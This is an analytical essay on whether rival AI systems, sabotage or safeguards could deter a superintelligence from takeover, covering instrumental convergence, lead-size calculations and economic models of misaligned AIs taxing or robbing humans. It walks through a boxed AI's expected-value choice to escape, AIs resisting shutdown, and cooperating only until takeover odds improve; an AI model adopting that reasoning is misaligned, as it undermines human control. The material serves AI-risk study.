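# Whether rival AI systems or safeguards installed beforehand could stop a superintelligence from taking over

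## The argument for takeover when a superintelligence has no equals

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every domain. Since about 2008, some computer scientists and philosophers have argued that such a system might well attempt a takeover, which means trying to gain lasting control of the future against the will of humans. They argue that almost any goal would give it enough reason to try, even if it didn't hate people and nobody had told it to take over, provided it was good at working out how to reach that goal.

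The classic argument for takeover assumes that the superintelligence has no equals and that nobody installed safeguards beforehand to restrain it. But it might have peers, other AI systems of comparable capability, that could resist it or reveal to humans what it is doing. Humans might also install safeguards while the system is still too weak to defeat them. Either kind of check has to break some step of the classic argument, so this section lays out the steps first.

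### Why intelligence does not settle goals

People tend to conflate how intelligent an agent is with what it wants, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated the two in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His *orthogonality thesis* holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning something it pursues for its own sake. For example, an AI could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or only about making paperclips.

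The thesis sounds less strange given that Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, which can serve any end. An obvious objection is that a clever enough mind would see what is truly good and want different things as a result. Bostrom replies that even if moral truths move everyone who fully grasps them, a machine could be a superb planner and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them, or have other desires strong enough to override their influence.

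The orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible. Bostrom points out that it leaves open how hard it would be to build a superintelligence with any particular goal, although he suspects that one whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would be easier to build than one that values human welfare. The takeover argument also requires that developers actually build a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals differ from those they or its users intended. Whether they would depends on training methods and is disputed, but the classic argument mostly assumes they would.

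### Why many goals lead to the same behaviour

The next step comes from an older paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), in which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will develop certain "drives". When he presented the idea at a conference in Memphis in March 2008 (transcript published as *AGI-08 Talk*, 2009), he used the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

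A chess-playing robot can't play once it is switched off, so it has reason to stop people from switching it off. It also has reason to copy itself onto other machines and to take resources that belong to others, because more resources let it pursue chess more effectively. It has reason to rewrite itself too, since a better algorithm would improve every future game, but it must do so carefully, because a future version that no longer cared about chess would be a disaster by the present version's standards. Very little of this reasoning depends on the goal being chess. Most goals require physical and computational resources, as Omohundro (2013) put it in *Rational agents have universal drives*, and more resources usually allow better outcomes.

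Bostrom turned this into the *instrumental convergence thesis*. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps achieve something else. The thesis is that a few instrumental goals help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed five: preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving technology, and acquiring resources. For software, he thought keeping final goals unchanged was in a sense more basic than self-preservation, because a program that can copy itself has little reason to care which copy survives, as long as something with the same goal does.

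In Bostrom's view, how far an agent would take this depends on whether anyone can oppose it. A *singleton* is a single decision-maker at the highest level, with no rival able to oppose it. A world government could be one, but he was worried about a superintelligent machine. He thought the first superintelligence might become a singleton by gaining a "decisive advantage" over everyone else. Later writers usually call this a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the rest of the world. How large that lead would have to be is a hard question.

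Bostrom argued that a singleton would seek far more resources than the hardware it needs to run on, even though it may lack the desire for status and influence that largely drives humans to accumulate wealth. Once it can build self-replicating space probes, a single successful launch is enough to gradually settle much of the observable universe, so expansion is worthwhile even if each extra bit of matter is worth very little. He applied this even to an AI whose final goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use further resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check is worth less than the last, but the AI keeps checking as long as this has no downside and it has no better use for the resources.

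A singleton calculating pi has an instrumental reason, in many situations, to remove humans, because they might interfere and because they consist of matter that has other uses. Bostrom allowed that promoting human welfare might be made the best way for the machine to get more digits. But its conduct "would instantly take a sinister turn" if it ever expected more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating.

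### The exceptions in the original papers

Neither author claimed that all this holds without exception, and the exceptions are where peers and safeguards come in.

Omohundro defined his drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", but he did not think every means of counteracting them would work. If engineers used the operating system to keep an AI away from its own code, he thought a capable system would treat the barrier as another problem to solve. If they gave it a revulsion against modifying itself, it might build a second agent to run the modified computations for it. He called preventing self-improvement "a hopeless task" and put his hopes in giving the systems human values from the start. Some goals conflict directly with the drives. The LessWrong Wiki entry *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible, though few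 developers would want to build such a system.

Bostrom made an exception for agents with rivals. He wrote that unlimited acquisition of resources may not be worthwhile for agents that lack the technology to do it easily, and that the same may hold for agents competing with others "of similar powers". For example, a latecomer may have nothing to colonise if its competitors have already claimed every resource within reach. More generally, he judged that a superintelligence's instrumental reasons are "complicated by strategic considerations in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend" when it cannot rule out the existence of other superintelligences. He added in a footnote that the machine may suspect it lives in a simulation run by another superintelligence, and adjust its conduct to whatever it guesses the simulation is for.

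Rivals can also give an agent a reason to change its own goals, which a singleton would hardly ever have. Omohundro, crediting the researcher Carl Shulman, described an agent that gives itself a desire to retaliate even at a loss to itself, then shows this to an opponent as a deterrent. Bostrom described an agent that makes keeping its word a final goal and lets others verify the change so that they will trade with it. It is far from obvious which of these changes would help humans.

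### When an attempt pays

The argument so far shows that power would be useful to have, but not that it is worth trying to get. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, observes that a billion dollars would help him pursue his ends, yet he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take more time than the wealth is worth to him and would probably fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents usually have several goals at once. Thorstad could use the money in a bank, but he would not rob it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that a case for catastrophe must show that AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would be willing to disempower humanity to get it.

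A simple inequality takes in both points. Let *p* be the chance that a takeover attempt succeeds. An agent that maximises expected value attempts takeover only if

*p* × (value of success) + (1 − *p*) × (value of failure) > value of cooperating.

This is the takeover condition. The values in it are the agent's own, so it already accounts for the scruples Thorstad raises. An agent that cares about people gets less out of a successful takeover. The probability is also the agent's own estimate. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* assumes that an AI which rationally seeks takeover must see some realistic chance of success, and that its view of the odds is reasonably accurate. An overconfident AI may attempt a takeover even when a safeguard would have deterred a better-informed one, and the safeguard then has to stop the attempt.

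Anna Salamon gave the standard illustration in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk drawing on joint work with Shulman. A young AI confined to a box considers escaping. It estimates an 80% chance that it would take over the universe and a 20% chance that humans would catch it and shut it down. If it stays and cooperates, it is certain to get a reward, though one it values less than the universe.

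Salamon did not put numbers on the values, so suppose that the AI values the universe at 100, being shut down at 0 and the reward at 50. Trying is then worth 0.8 × 100 = 80, and it tries. Now let peers or safeguards cut its chance of success to 30%. Trying is worth 30, and it takes the reward. With these values the break-even point is a 50% chance of success. In general it is (C − F) / (S − F), where S, F and C stand for the values of success, failure and cooperating. A few variations:

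| Situation | Chance of success | Success | Failure | Cooperating | Value of trying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salamon's boxed AI | 80% | 100 | 0 | 50 | 80 | Attempt |
| Peers or safeguards lower the odds | 30% | 100 | 0 | 50 | 30 | Cooperate |
| Odds still high, failure much worse | 80% | 100 | −200 | 50 | 40 | Cooperate |
| Odds still high, larger reward | 80% | 100 | 0 | 90 | 80 | Cooperate |
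| Odds low, AI half-expects humans to break the promise | 30% | 100 | 0 | 25 | 30 | Attempt |
| Odds low until a peer with the same goal helps | 80% | 100 | 0 | 50 | 80 | Attempt |
| Odds low until a peer with another goal helps for half the gains | 80% | 50 | 0 | 50 | 40 | Cooperate |

A check on takeover can work by making success less likely, failure worse for the superintelligence, or cooperation more rewarding. Making failure worse is probably the hardest of the three. For a machine that cares only about paperclips, shutdown is already close to the worst outcome, so humans can do little to make failure worse unless the machine has paperclips to lose.

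Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that when an AI could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity, its lower chance of success also weakens its motive for conflict. In the example above, the AI would not attempt a takeover at all once its chance of success fell from 80% to 30%, so humanity would not face a 30% risk. The effect is stronger if the AI's goals take few resources to satisfy, since a small certain reward may then be worth almost as much to it as the universe.

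The same table shows how a peer can make things worse. The takeover condition doesn't require the second AI to side with humans. If it helps the first AI, *p* goes up. If it also shares the first AI's goal, the two don't have to divide the gains, so the attempt is as attractive as it would be for a single stronger system. Copies of one AI are the obvious worry here. A helper with different goals wants a share, which makes the joint attempt less attractive to each AI. How much less depends on how well each could achieve its goals with half the universe.

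Salamon acknowledged that the scheme has limits. The AI may doubt that humans will keep their promise, or that human society will be stable enough to keep it. The bargain also works only if the AI's power falls in a middle range. Humans do not need the bargain if the AI is much weaker than they are, and no trade is possible if it is much stronger, because the AI is then more likely to escape successfully than humans are to keep their promise.

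The inequality describes one decision, but an AI that doesn't attempt takeover today may be able to next year. If it expects its chance of success to rise from 30% to 80%, part of what it gains by cooperating now is the chance to try later, so it will cooperate even for a poor reward. From outside, this looks the same as lasting cooperation. Bostrom's pi calculator, which behaves well until its situation changes, is an example.

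### How strong is the convergence?

Gallow's main objection involves an imagined superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are unknown. Following the orthogonality thesis, he draws those desires at random from all possible ones and asks which choices Sia is more likely to make than chance alone would suggest. In a one-off decision between two courses of action, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. This is because every possible desire that makes it rational to seize a power station, for example, has a mirror-image desire that makes it rational to leave the station alone.

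Gallow does find three biases when Sia has more options or makes decisions in sequence. Sia leans towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its desires as they are, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. He uses a counterexample to show that the third bias doesn't amount to a bias towards survival. Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Most of the available plans begin with pulling the trigger, so a Sia with random desires probably pulls it. He also doesn't think that removing humans clearly keeps options open, since other agents tend to force more decisions on an agent.

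The usual reply is that the 50/50 result rests on the wrong comparison. It holds between two complete plans, each specified to the last step, while the convergence thesis is about how plans begin. Suppose someone with unknown tastes can either build by hand or acquire good tools first. Given one particular hand-built hut and one particular house built with tools, they might prefer either. But far more buildings are possible with tools than without, so for most tastes the best plan starts with getting the tools. Gallow's one-off decisions include no comparable step that would put Sia in a better position for later.

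Gallow's sequential cases do contain something like it, and they support the reply. In one, Sia may take today's prize and stop, or wait for tomorrow's. With ten prizes and random desires, the first is Sia's favourite only one time in ten, so Sia waits the other nine. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also points out that biases of this sort remain in Gallow's own analysis. Gallow can answer that becoming smarter or inventing new technology makes the future harder to predict, and that the first bias he describes is against that. Nobody has shown which effect would be stronger in a realistic case. Gallow's random draw is also somewhat artificial, because it treats Sia's liking for one possible world as no guide to its liking for any other, whereas an agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will presumably like one with a million and one.

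Gallow makes a stronger point when he says that a "more likely" outcome can still be unlikely. He notes that people asked for a number between one and a billion favour round ones, but hardly anyone will say 500,000,000. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) gives precise odds less weight when the stakes are this high, since even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be "more than enough to worry about".

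Tarsney's paper is the most useful attempt so far to work out how much of the thesis is true. He defines an agent's power by the range of outcomes, or probabilities of outcomes, that it can bring about. If one position allows everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the position widens the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival mostly allows everything that destruction does and more, because a destroyed agent can only do nothing, and a surviving agent also has that option.

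But real choices usually make some outcomes easier to bring about and others harder, and for these choices Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will do. An agent that finds most outcomes fine wants the power to prevent the few terrible ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes worthless wants the power to bring about the few it likes. The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected value would do no better with anything else, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive.

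So the instrumental convergence thesis predicts most about an agent with a good chance of controlling everything, the singleton that Bostrom had in mind. Tarsney argues that in a world of many powers, even the strongest cannot hope for anything like total control, and pursuing power is risky and rules out other things an agent might want. He concludes that the thesis may predict relatively little about what AI systems would do in such a world.

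## How far ahead of its rivals a superintelligence would be

According to Tarsney's analysis, the classic argument is most predictive for a system with a good chance of controlling everything. A superintelligence would have that chance only if it had no rivals close enough to matter when it arrived. In late 2026 the leading AI developers were close together, at least on tests that outsiders can run. But a lead of a few months today could later become a gap in power of almost any size, depending on how fast AI is improving by then.

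### The gap in late 2026

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The previous best was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five points is roughly four months of progress at the usual pace, but by the middle of November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) lists both at the top of the index. The newsletter's October issue (Mantell and Stewart 2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Argon level with Claude Fable 5.1, just below the two models that then shared first place.

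The developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind these companies. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights a month earlier. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

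The gap is wider in cybersecurity, which probably matters more than most skills for carrying out or resisting a takeover. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, likens GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to the closed models of six to seven months earlier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, and put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open-weight models. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

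All these figures leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A system could attempt a takeover from inside the laboratory that built it, so the relevant comparison is between developers' best models, released or not. If one company withholds its best model for six months while its rival releases everything immediately, the public scores could show a tie when the first company is half a year ahead. They could also overstate a lead if the second-place company is withholding its best model.

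The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison using 17 benchmarks, finds open models four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions but eight to ten months behind on private ones, plausibly because developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to questions they can see. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi ranked second on another company's index in October, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Averaging results into a single score can also hide an important lead. Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, which is probably the better guide to who could automate AI research first.

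Benchmark scores also don't measure how many copies of a model its owner can run. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. A Chinese developer whose model matched the best American one could still be running far fewer copies.

### Why a lead in months does not fix a lead in power

If a follower reaches each level of capability a time *L* after the leader, and capability doubles every *d*, then the leader is *L*/*d* doublings ahead. This makes it 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the follower.

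| Capability doubles every | One-week lead | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.01 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 1.05 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 1 week | 2 times | about 8,000 times | about 67 million times |

Saying that capability has doubled only makes sense if it is measured on a scale where doubling is meaningful. Epoch's index isn't such a scale, because a score of 174 doesn't represent twice the capability of a score of 87. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use a better unit in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They define *AI research effort* as the number of remote human researchers needed to contribute as much as all the AI systems then running. If the trends they describe continue until AI research effort equals that of humans, they expect it to keep growing at least 25-fold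 a year.

That is a doubling about every 2.6 months, so a three-month lead multiplies capability by 2.2 and a six-month lead by 5. They also consider 75-fold growth a year, to allow for improvements made to models after their main training, which raises the factors to about 3 and 9. These are large advantages for a company over a competitor, but they are far below 8,000. For a three-month lead to produce that factor, AI systems would have to speed up AI research so much that capability doubled every week.

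Some people do expect an acceleration of that kind. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", according to which the first developer to automate AI research gets a self-reinforcing lead that can only grow. It cites the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of "mere months" could be the difference between having roughly human-level systems and having substantially superhuman ones.

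If doublings come at a steady rate, the absolute gap between leader and follower grows, but the ratio of their capabilities stays the same. The ratio grows only if the doublings speed up. For example, a leader three months ahead might start doubling every week while its follower is still doubling every three months. The leader starts out twice as capable as the follower, and thirteen weeks later it is about 8,000 times as capable, though it is still only three months ahead.

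A project that is ahead of each of its rivals may still be less capable than all of them combined. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, explains that he used the word "superpower" for an ability that substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. Suppose the leader has four rivals. If each is half as capable as the leader, together they have twice its capability. If each is only one eight-thousandth as capable, together they have about one two-thousandth of it. This addition is crude, since a thousand weak chess players can't combine to play like a grandmaster, and it assumes that the rivals would work together. Even so, it shows why being twice as capable as each rival is a poor basis for taking over the world.

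Even an enormous lead in intelligence might not bring an equally large lead in power. In a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared without making animals spectacularly powerful. Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse, and Davis asked whether it might be closer to the gap between an elephant and a mouse. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and simulation much more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments. A leader would also have to build whatever weapons its AI designed. Hacking needs hardly any experiments or manufacturing, so a leader could probably turn a lead in hacking into power sooner than a lead in materials science.

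### Would the leader pull away?

Bostrom made the main case for a decisive lead in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote the speed of improvement as a fraction, with the effort going into improving the system on top and the system's resistance to improvement underneath:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

At first humans supply nearly all of the effort to improve the system. After a *crossover point* the system supplies most of it, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. Capability then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, and faster if recalcitrance falls. Bostrom thought it fairly likely that this would happen quickly.

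Bostrom compared the length of a takeoff, the rise from human-level AI to superintelligence, with the usual gap between competitors. In past technology races between states, the runner-up was typically a few months to a few years behind. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the United States launched a satellite about four months after the Soviet Union did. If takeoff lasts days, a rival a few months behind won't have begun its own when the leader finishes. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting months or years could go either way.

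The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years and didn't take over the world, which shows that having a lead doesn't always mean using it. Bostrom answered that human governments hold back for reasons that might not apply to a machine, such as dislike of risk, moral limits and the difficulty of keeping a large organisation behind a plan.

The economist Robin Hanson has argued against the sudden version since at least 2008, when he debated it at length with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson thinks progress usually comes from many small innovations in different places, which spread through trade, copying and staff changing jobs. One project would have to out-innovate the rest of the world to leave it behind, and he saw no reason to expect a single insight large enough to do that. Britain led the Industrial Revolution and gained a lot from it, but other countries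 copied its methods.

The comparison with Britain is weak because an AI company could copy its best AI engineers a million times overnight, which Britain couldn't do with its human ones. A company that automates its research depends much less on outside ideas and can keep its own secret. Hanson also expected AI to need a large stock of specialised knowledge and tools, accumulated gradually, but general methods trained on huge amounts of data have done much better than he expected. He seems closer to right about the race between companies, since the same general methods have worked for several of them at about the same time.

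In the essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that change will be gradual. Before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, he wrote, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. Competition will therefore push people to build and use each intermediate version. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even a four-year doubling would mean growth several times faster than today's. But in his scenario, the world would already be full of AI systems nearly as good as the first superintelligence when it arrived.

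Yudkowsky's best reply is that AI research could have a threshold like a nuclear reactor's. In 1942 physicists in Chicago built a reactor by adding uranium and graphite layer by layer. The pile grew steadily, but once each fission caused slightly more than one further fission on average, the reaction grew on its own. If AI research has a similar threshold, steady progress below it would be a poor guide to what happens above it. Christiano can answer that a reactor just below the threshold is of little use, whereas an AI that does half of a researcher's work is very useful, so companies will deploy it and AI research will begin to speed up early.

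A simple calculation partly supports both of them. Suppose AI does a fraction *f* of the steps in AI research instantly, while humans do the remaining steps at their old speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Automating half the steps doubles its speed, so people would see the acceleration coming, as Christiano expects. Automating 90% of the steps makes research ten times as fast, and 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. Most of the acceleration therefore comes from the last few steps, and a company that automates those steps three months before its rivals could pull away from them after years of close competition. Shortages of computing power would reduce this effect, because even an AI that does its own work instantly has to wait for experiments to run.

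The record up to late 2026 fits Hanson's and Christiano's expectations about competition better than a sudden breakaway. The best score has risen fairly steadily, and the leading companies have kept catching up with one another. Fable 5.2 scored above the trend, but Bogaart and colleagues treat it as a single data point. This is not strong evidence against Bostrom, who expected a breakaway only after the crossover point. Hong tested six models, including the two leaders, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Such models are probably still far from able to run AI research by themselves.

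### Deterrence by sabotage

If the gap might open suddenly, rivals could try to prevent it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe a form of deterrence they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation that made a first strike suicidal during the Cold War.

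Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no major state could safely let a rival build superintelligence alone. A rival that kept control of it would dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would endanger everyone, including the state that stood by. So each state has a reason to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance. A state could begin by spying, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run, then openly attack power supplies or data centres, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Since every state can expect this, none gains much by racing ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotage is easy enough that the great powers are already in this position. They want states to make it more stable by spelling out the steps of escalation, building data centres away from cities and allowing inspections.

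A big advantage of sabotage as a check is that the saboteur doesn't need to match its target. A state with a tenth of the world's AI chips can still cut a cable. Weaker AI models can do damage too. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, is more than half a year behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. In an Epoch experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, it still built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. Such attacks wouldn't have to destroy a project to keep it level with its rivals, since a three-month delay cancels a three-month lead.

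But the comparison with nuclear weapons is partly misleading, because nuclear retaliation works after the other side has attacked, whereas sabotage has to come before the other side succeeds. After that, a superintelligence might be able to defend its own data centres. Sabotage therefore depends on seeing the danger in time, and in this respect it is closer to Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor than to the Cold War stand-off.

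Rival governments could find it hard to notice a project's progress in time to stop it. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but not a better algorithm or what the chips inside are doing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that existing assessments of what it can do are often very inaccurate. Spies could fill in some of what is missing, since company staff talk and company networks leak. But if capability is doubling every week and a government needs three months to notice, decide and act, the project will be about 8,000 times as capable when the attack comes as it was when the warning signs appeared.

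It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. A missile launch is a definite event, whereas AI takes over AI research gradually. Rendall and colleagues think we may already be seeing the early stages, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents. A state that attacked now would be attacking ordinary business, but if it waited for proof it might act too late. Supporters of deterrence can fairly say that a threat needn't have an exact trigger to work, because a developer unsure how much progress would provoke an attack may stop well short of it. But this works only if the developer believes an attack would come at some point, and years of unpunished progress would tend to suggest that it wouldn't.

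There is also a risk of war, because the states with the most advanced AI have nuclear weapons and bombing a data centre is an act of war. Rendall and colleagues describe how hidden cyberattacks could compromise a state's systems without its knowledge, so that both sides enter a confrontation expecting to win. Some analysts also fear that advanced AI could find an enemy's missile submarines or shoot down every missile it launches. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this because countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger".

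Deterrence of this kind is therefore most credible while progress is slow enough to monitor, which is also when a lead of a few months is least dangerous. It can influence the people building a superintelligence, but it doesn't affect whether one that already exists could take over. It could still be useful because it might persuade governments to agree on limits and inspections before anyone needs to attack.

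### How one group could still gain control

Stefan Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The estimate therefore covers takeover by humans, not by a misaligned AI. The two risks are related, because the capabilities that would let a misaligned AI take over could let whoever controls an aligned one do the same.

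Heads of government play a part in more than half of the 23%. In the two likeliest routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, to which Torges gives 2–10%, or a democratic leader teams up with a top AI company. The autocracy might get ahead by stealing model weights, sabotaging competitors, finding a different technical approach or investing on a huge scale. Stealing the leading model could let a rival catch up almost overnight, but Torges worries that the thief would then pull ahead. Torges also considers a deal between the leaders of the most powerful states. Rivals would offer no protection in that case, because they would have agreed to share control.

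Company leaders acting without a head of government account for only about 8%. Torges's main reason is that a government would probably notice a company at home gaining too much power, and could step in. It would use police, courts and soldiers, so here too the check doesn't depend on having an equally good AI. But the check lasts only as long as those institutions are stronger than whatever the company has built.

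These figures are rough. Torges combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, gives a range for each route and adds up the midpoints. The total is also sensitive to another guess, a 70% chance that some country gains a decisive strategic advantage. If that were 35% and nothing else changed, the estimates for most routes would fall by about half.

Even so, 70% is high for anyone hoping that rivals will keep a superintelligence in check. But the figure refers to countries, and one country can have several leading developers, as the United States does with Anthropic and OpenAI. If the United States pulled far ahead of China, the two companies' best systems might still match each other, unless one company also pulled away from the other or the government merged their projects.

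## Rival superintelligences competing for what humans produce

If the leading developers stay close in capability, the first superintelligence will soon have equals. This would help humans most obviously if one of those equals sided with them. The economist Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that it might help even if none did. Superintelligences that care nothing for people may still want what people produce, and one that plans to keep taking it has a reason to leave people able to produce more.

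### Stealing, skimming and leaving

In Thompson's example, a misaligned superintelligence wants zinc for its paperclips, and humans own the zinc. If a government could punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI would buy the zinc. Thompson then assumes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but that equally strong AIs are nearby. Each can take from the humans in its own area but not from the other AIs.

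In each period of an endlessly repeated game, the AI can trade, steal everything, or *skim*, which means taking some of the zinc but leaving enough that people stay. The humans see what it did and can then move part of their production to a rival's area. Thompson assumes that the humans leave for good after a single theft.

Let *S* be what the AI gets in a period when it steals, *T* what it gets in each period when it skims, and *s* what it gets in each period after people have left, with *S* > *T* > *s*. Thompson ranks trading below even *s*, so this AI never pays for zinc, and skimming is the best treatment humans can expect from it.

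The AI's choice depends on its discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much it values the next period compared with this one. Skimming forever is worth *T* + δ*T* + δ²*T* + …, which adds up to *T*/(1 − δ). Stealing is worth *S* now and *s* in every later period, or *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). The AI therefore skims if

*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives Thompson's condition:

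δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The right-hand side is what the AI gains today by stealing instead of skimming. The left-hand side is the discounted value of the output it loses by driving people away. If *S* = 10, *T* = 6 and *s* = 2, the condition becomes 8δ ≥ 4, so the AI skims if δ is at least 0.5.

| Discount factor | Value of skimming forever | Value of stealing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
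| 0.2 | 7.5 | 10.5 | Steal |
| 0.5 | 12 | 12 | Equal |
| 0.9 | 60 | 28 | Skim |

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because software with backups doesn't die of old age and most of its existence lies in the future. He therefore warns against training AI systems to care only about the short term, which some alignment researchers have proposed to make them less inclined to seek power. A short-sighted AI may well be less likely to become powerful, but one that did would be a worse master.

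An AI that expects to live a long time can still be impatient. If it can double its resources every year by reinvesting them, a tonne of zinc next year is worth only half as much to it as a tonne today. That puts δ at 0.5, the threshold in the example. If it can triple them, δ is a third and it steals. People expect roughly that rate of growth in an intelligence explosion, so the most dangerous time for humans could be the early years, when the AI has the most to gain from seizing everything at once.

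### What competition adds

Thompson also considers a superintelligence with no rivals. People can't leave, so it can tax them instead of skimming, taking enough to profit but leaving them a reason to keep working. If it takes everything, they produce less from then on. The condition for taxing is again δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*, but here *s* is low because people have stopped working, not because they have left.

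The idea comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure autocrat has an "encompassing interest" in the prosperity of the people he taxes. It implies that a patient superintelligence has a reason to hold back even without rivals, so the condition alone doesn't show that competition protects anyone.

Competition lets humans leave one superintelligence for another. An impatient superintelligence with no rivals robs them in every period, but if they can leave, they are robbed once and then live under a rival that takes less. Leaving helps only if the rival is more patient than the AI they left. If all the superintelligences were trained similarly and are impatient, people who leave will be robbed again.

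Competition might also push AIs to take less. This is good for humans while it lasts, but it can weaken an AI's reason for restraint. Suppose rivals force the AI in the example to cut its skim from 6 to 4. The threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75, because the AI now has less future income to lose by stealing. Making it easier for people to leave has the opposite effect. If everyone would leave after a theft, so that *s* fell from 2 to 0, the threshold with a skim of 6 would drop to 0.4. So humans would be safest where leaving is easy but the AIs still make a decent profit from the people who stay.

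### Refusing to produce

Thompson's bleakest case is a superintelligence with only one chance to take from humans, perhaps because many AIs have a weak claim to the same zinc. It has no future income to protect, so it has no reason to skim some of the zinc rather than take it all. But it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined yet, so humans can threaten to stop mining.

The humans now move first. If they mine a lot of zinc, the AI takes it all. If they mine only enough for themselves, robbing them is hardly worth the effort. The AI can then either ignore them or pay in advance for zinc they will mine later. Let *E* be what a purchase is worth to the AI and *I* what it gets by ignoring humans. It pays in advance if its discount factor for the short wait is at least *I*/*E*. With *E* = 6 and *I* = 3, it pays if it values zinc delivered later at least half as much as zinc delivered now. Thompson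 adapted this model from the economist Peter Leeson's work on producers and bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

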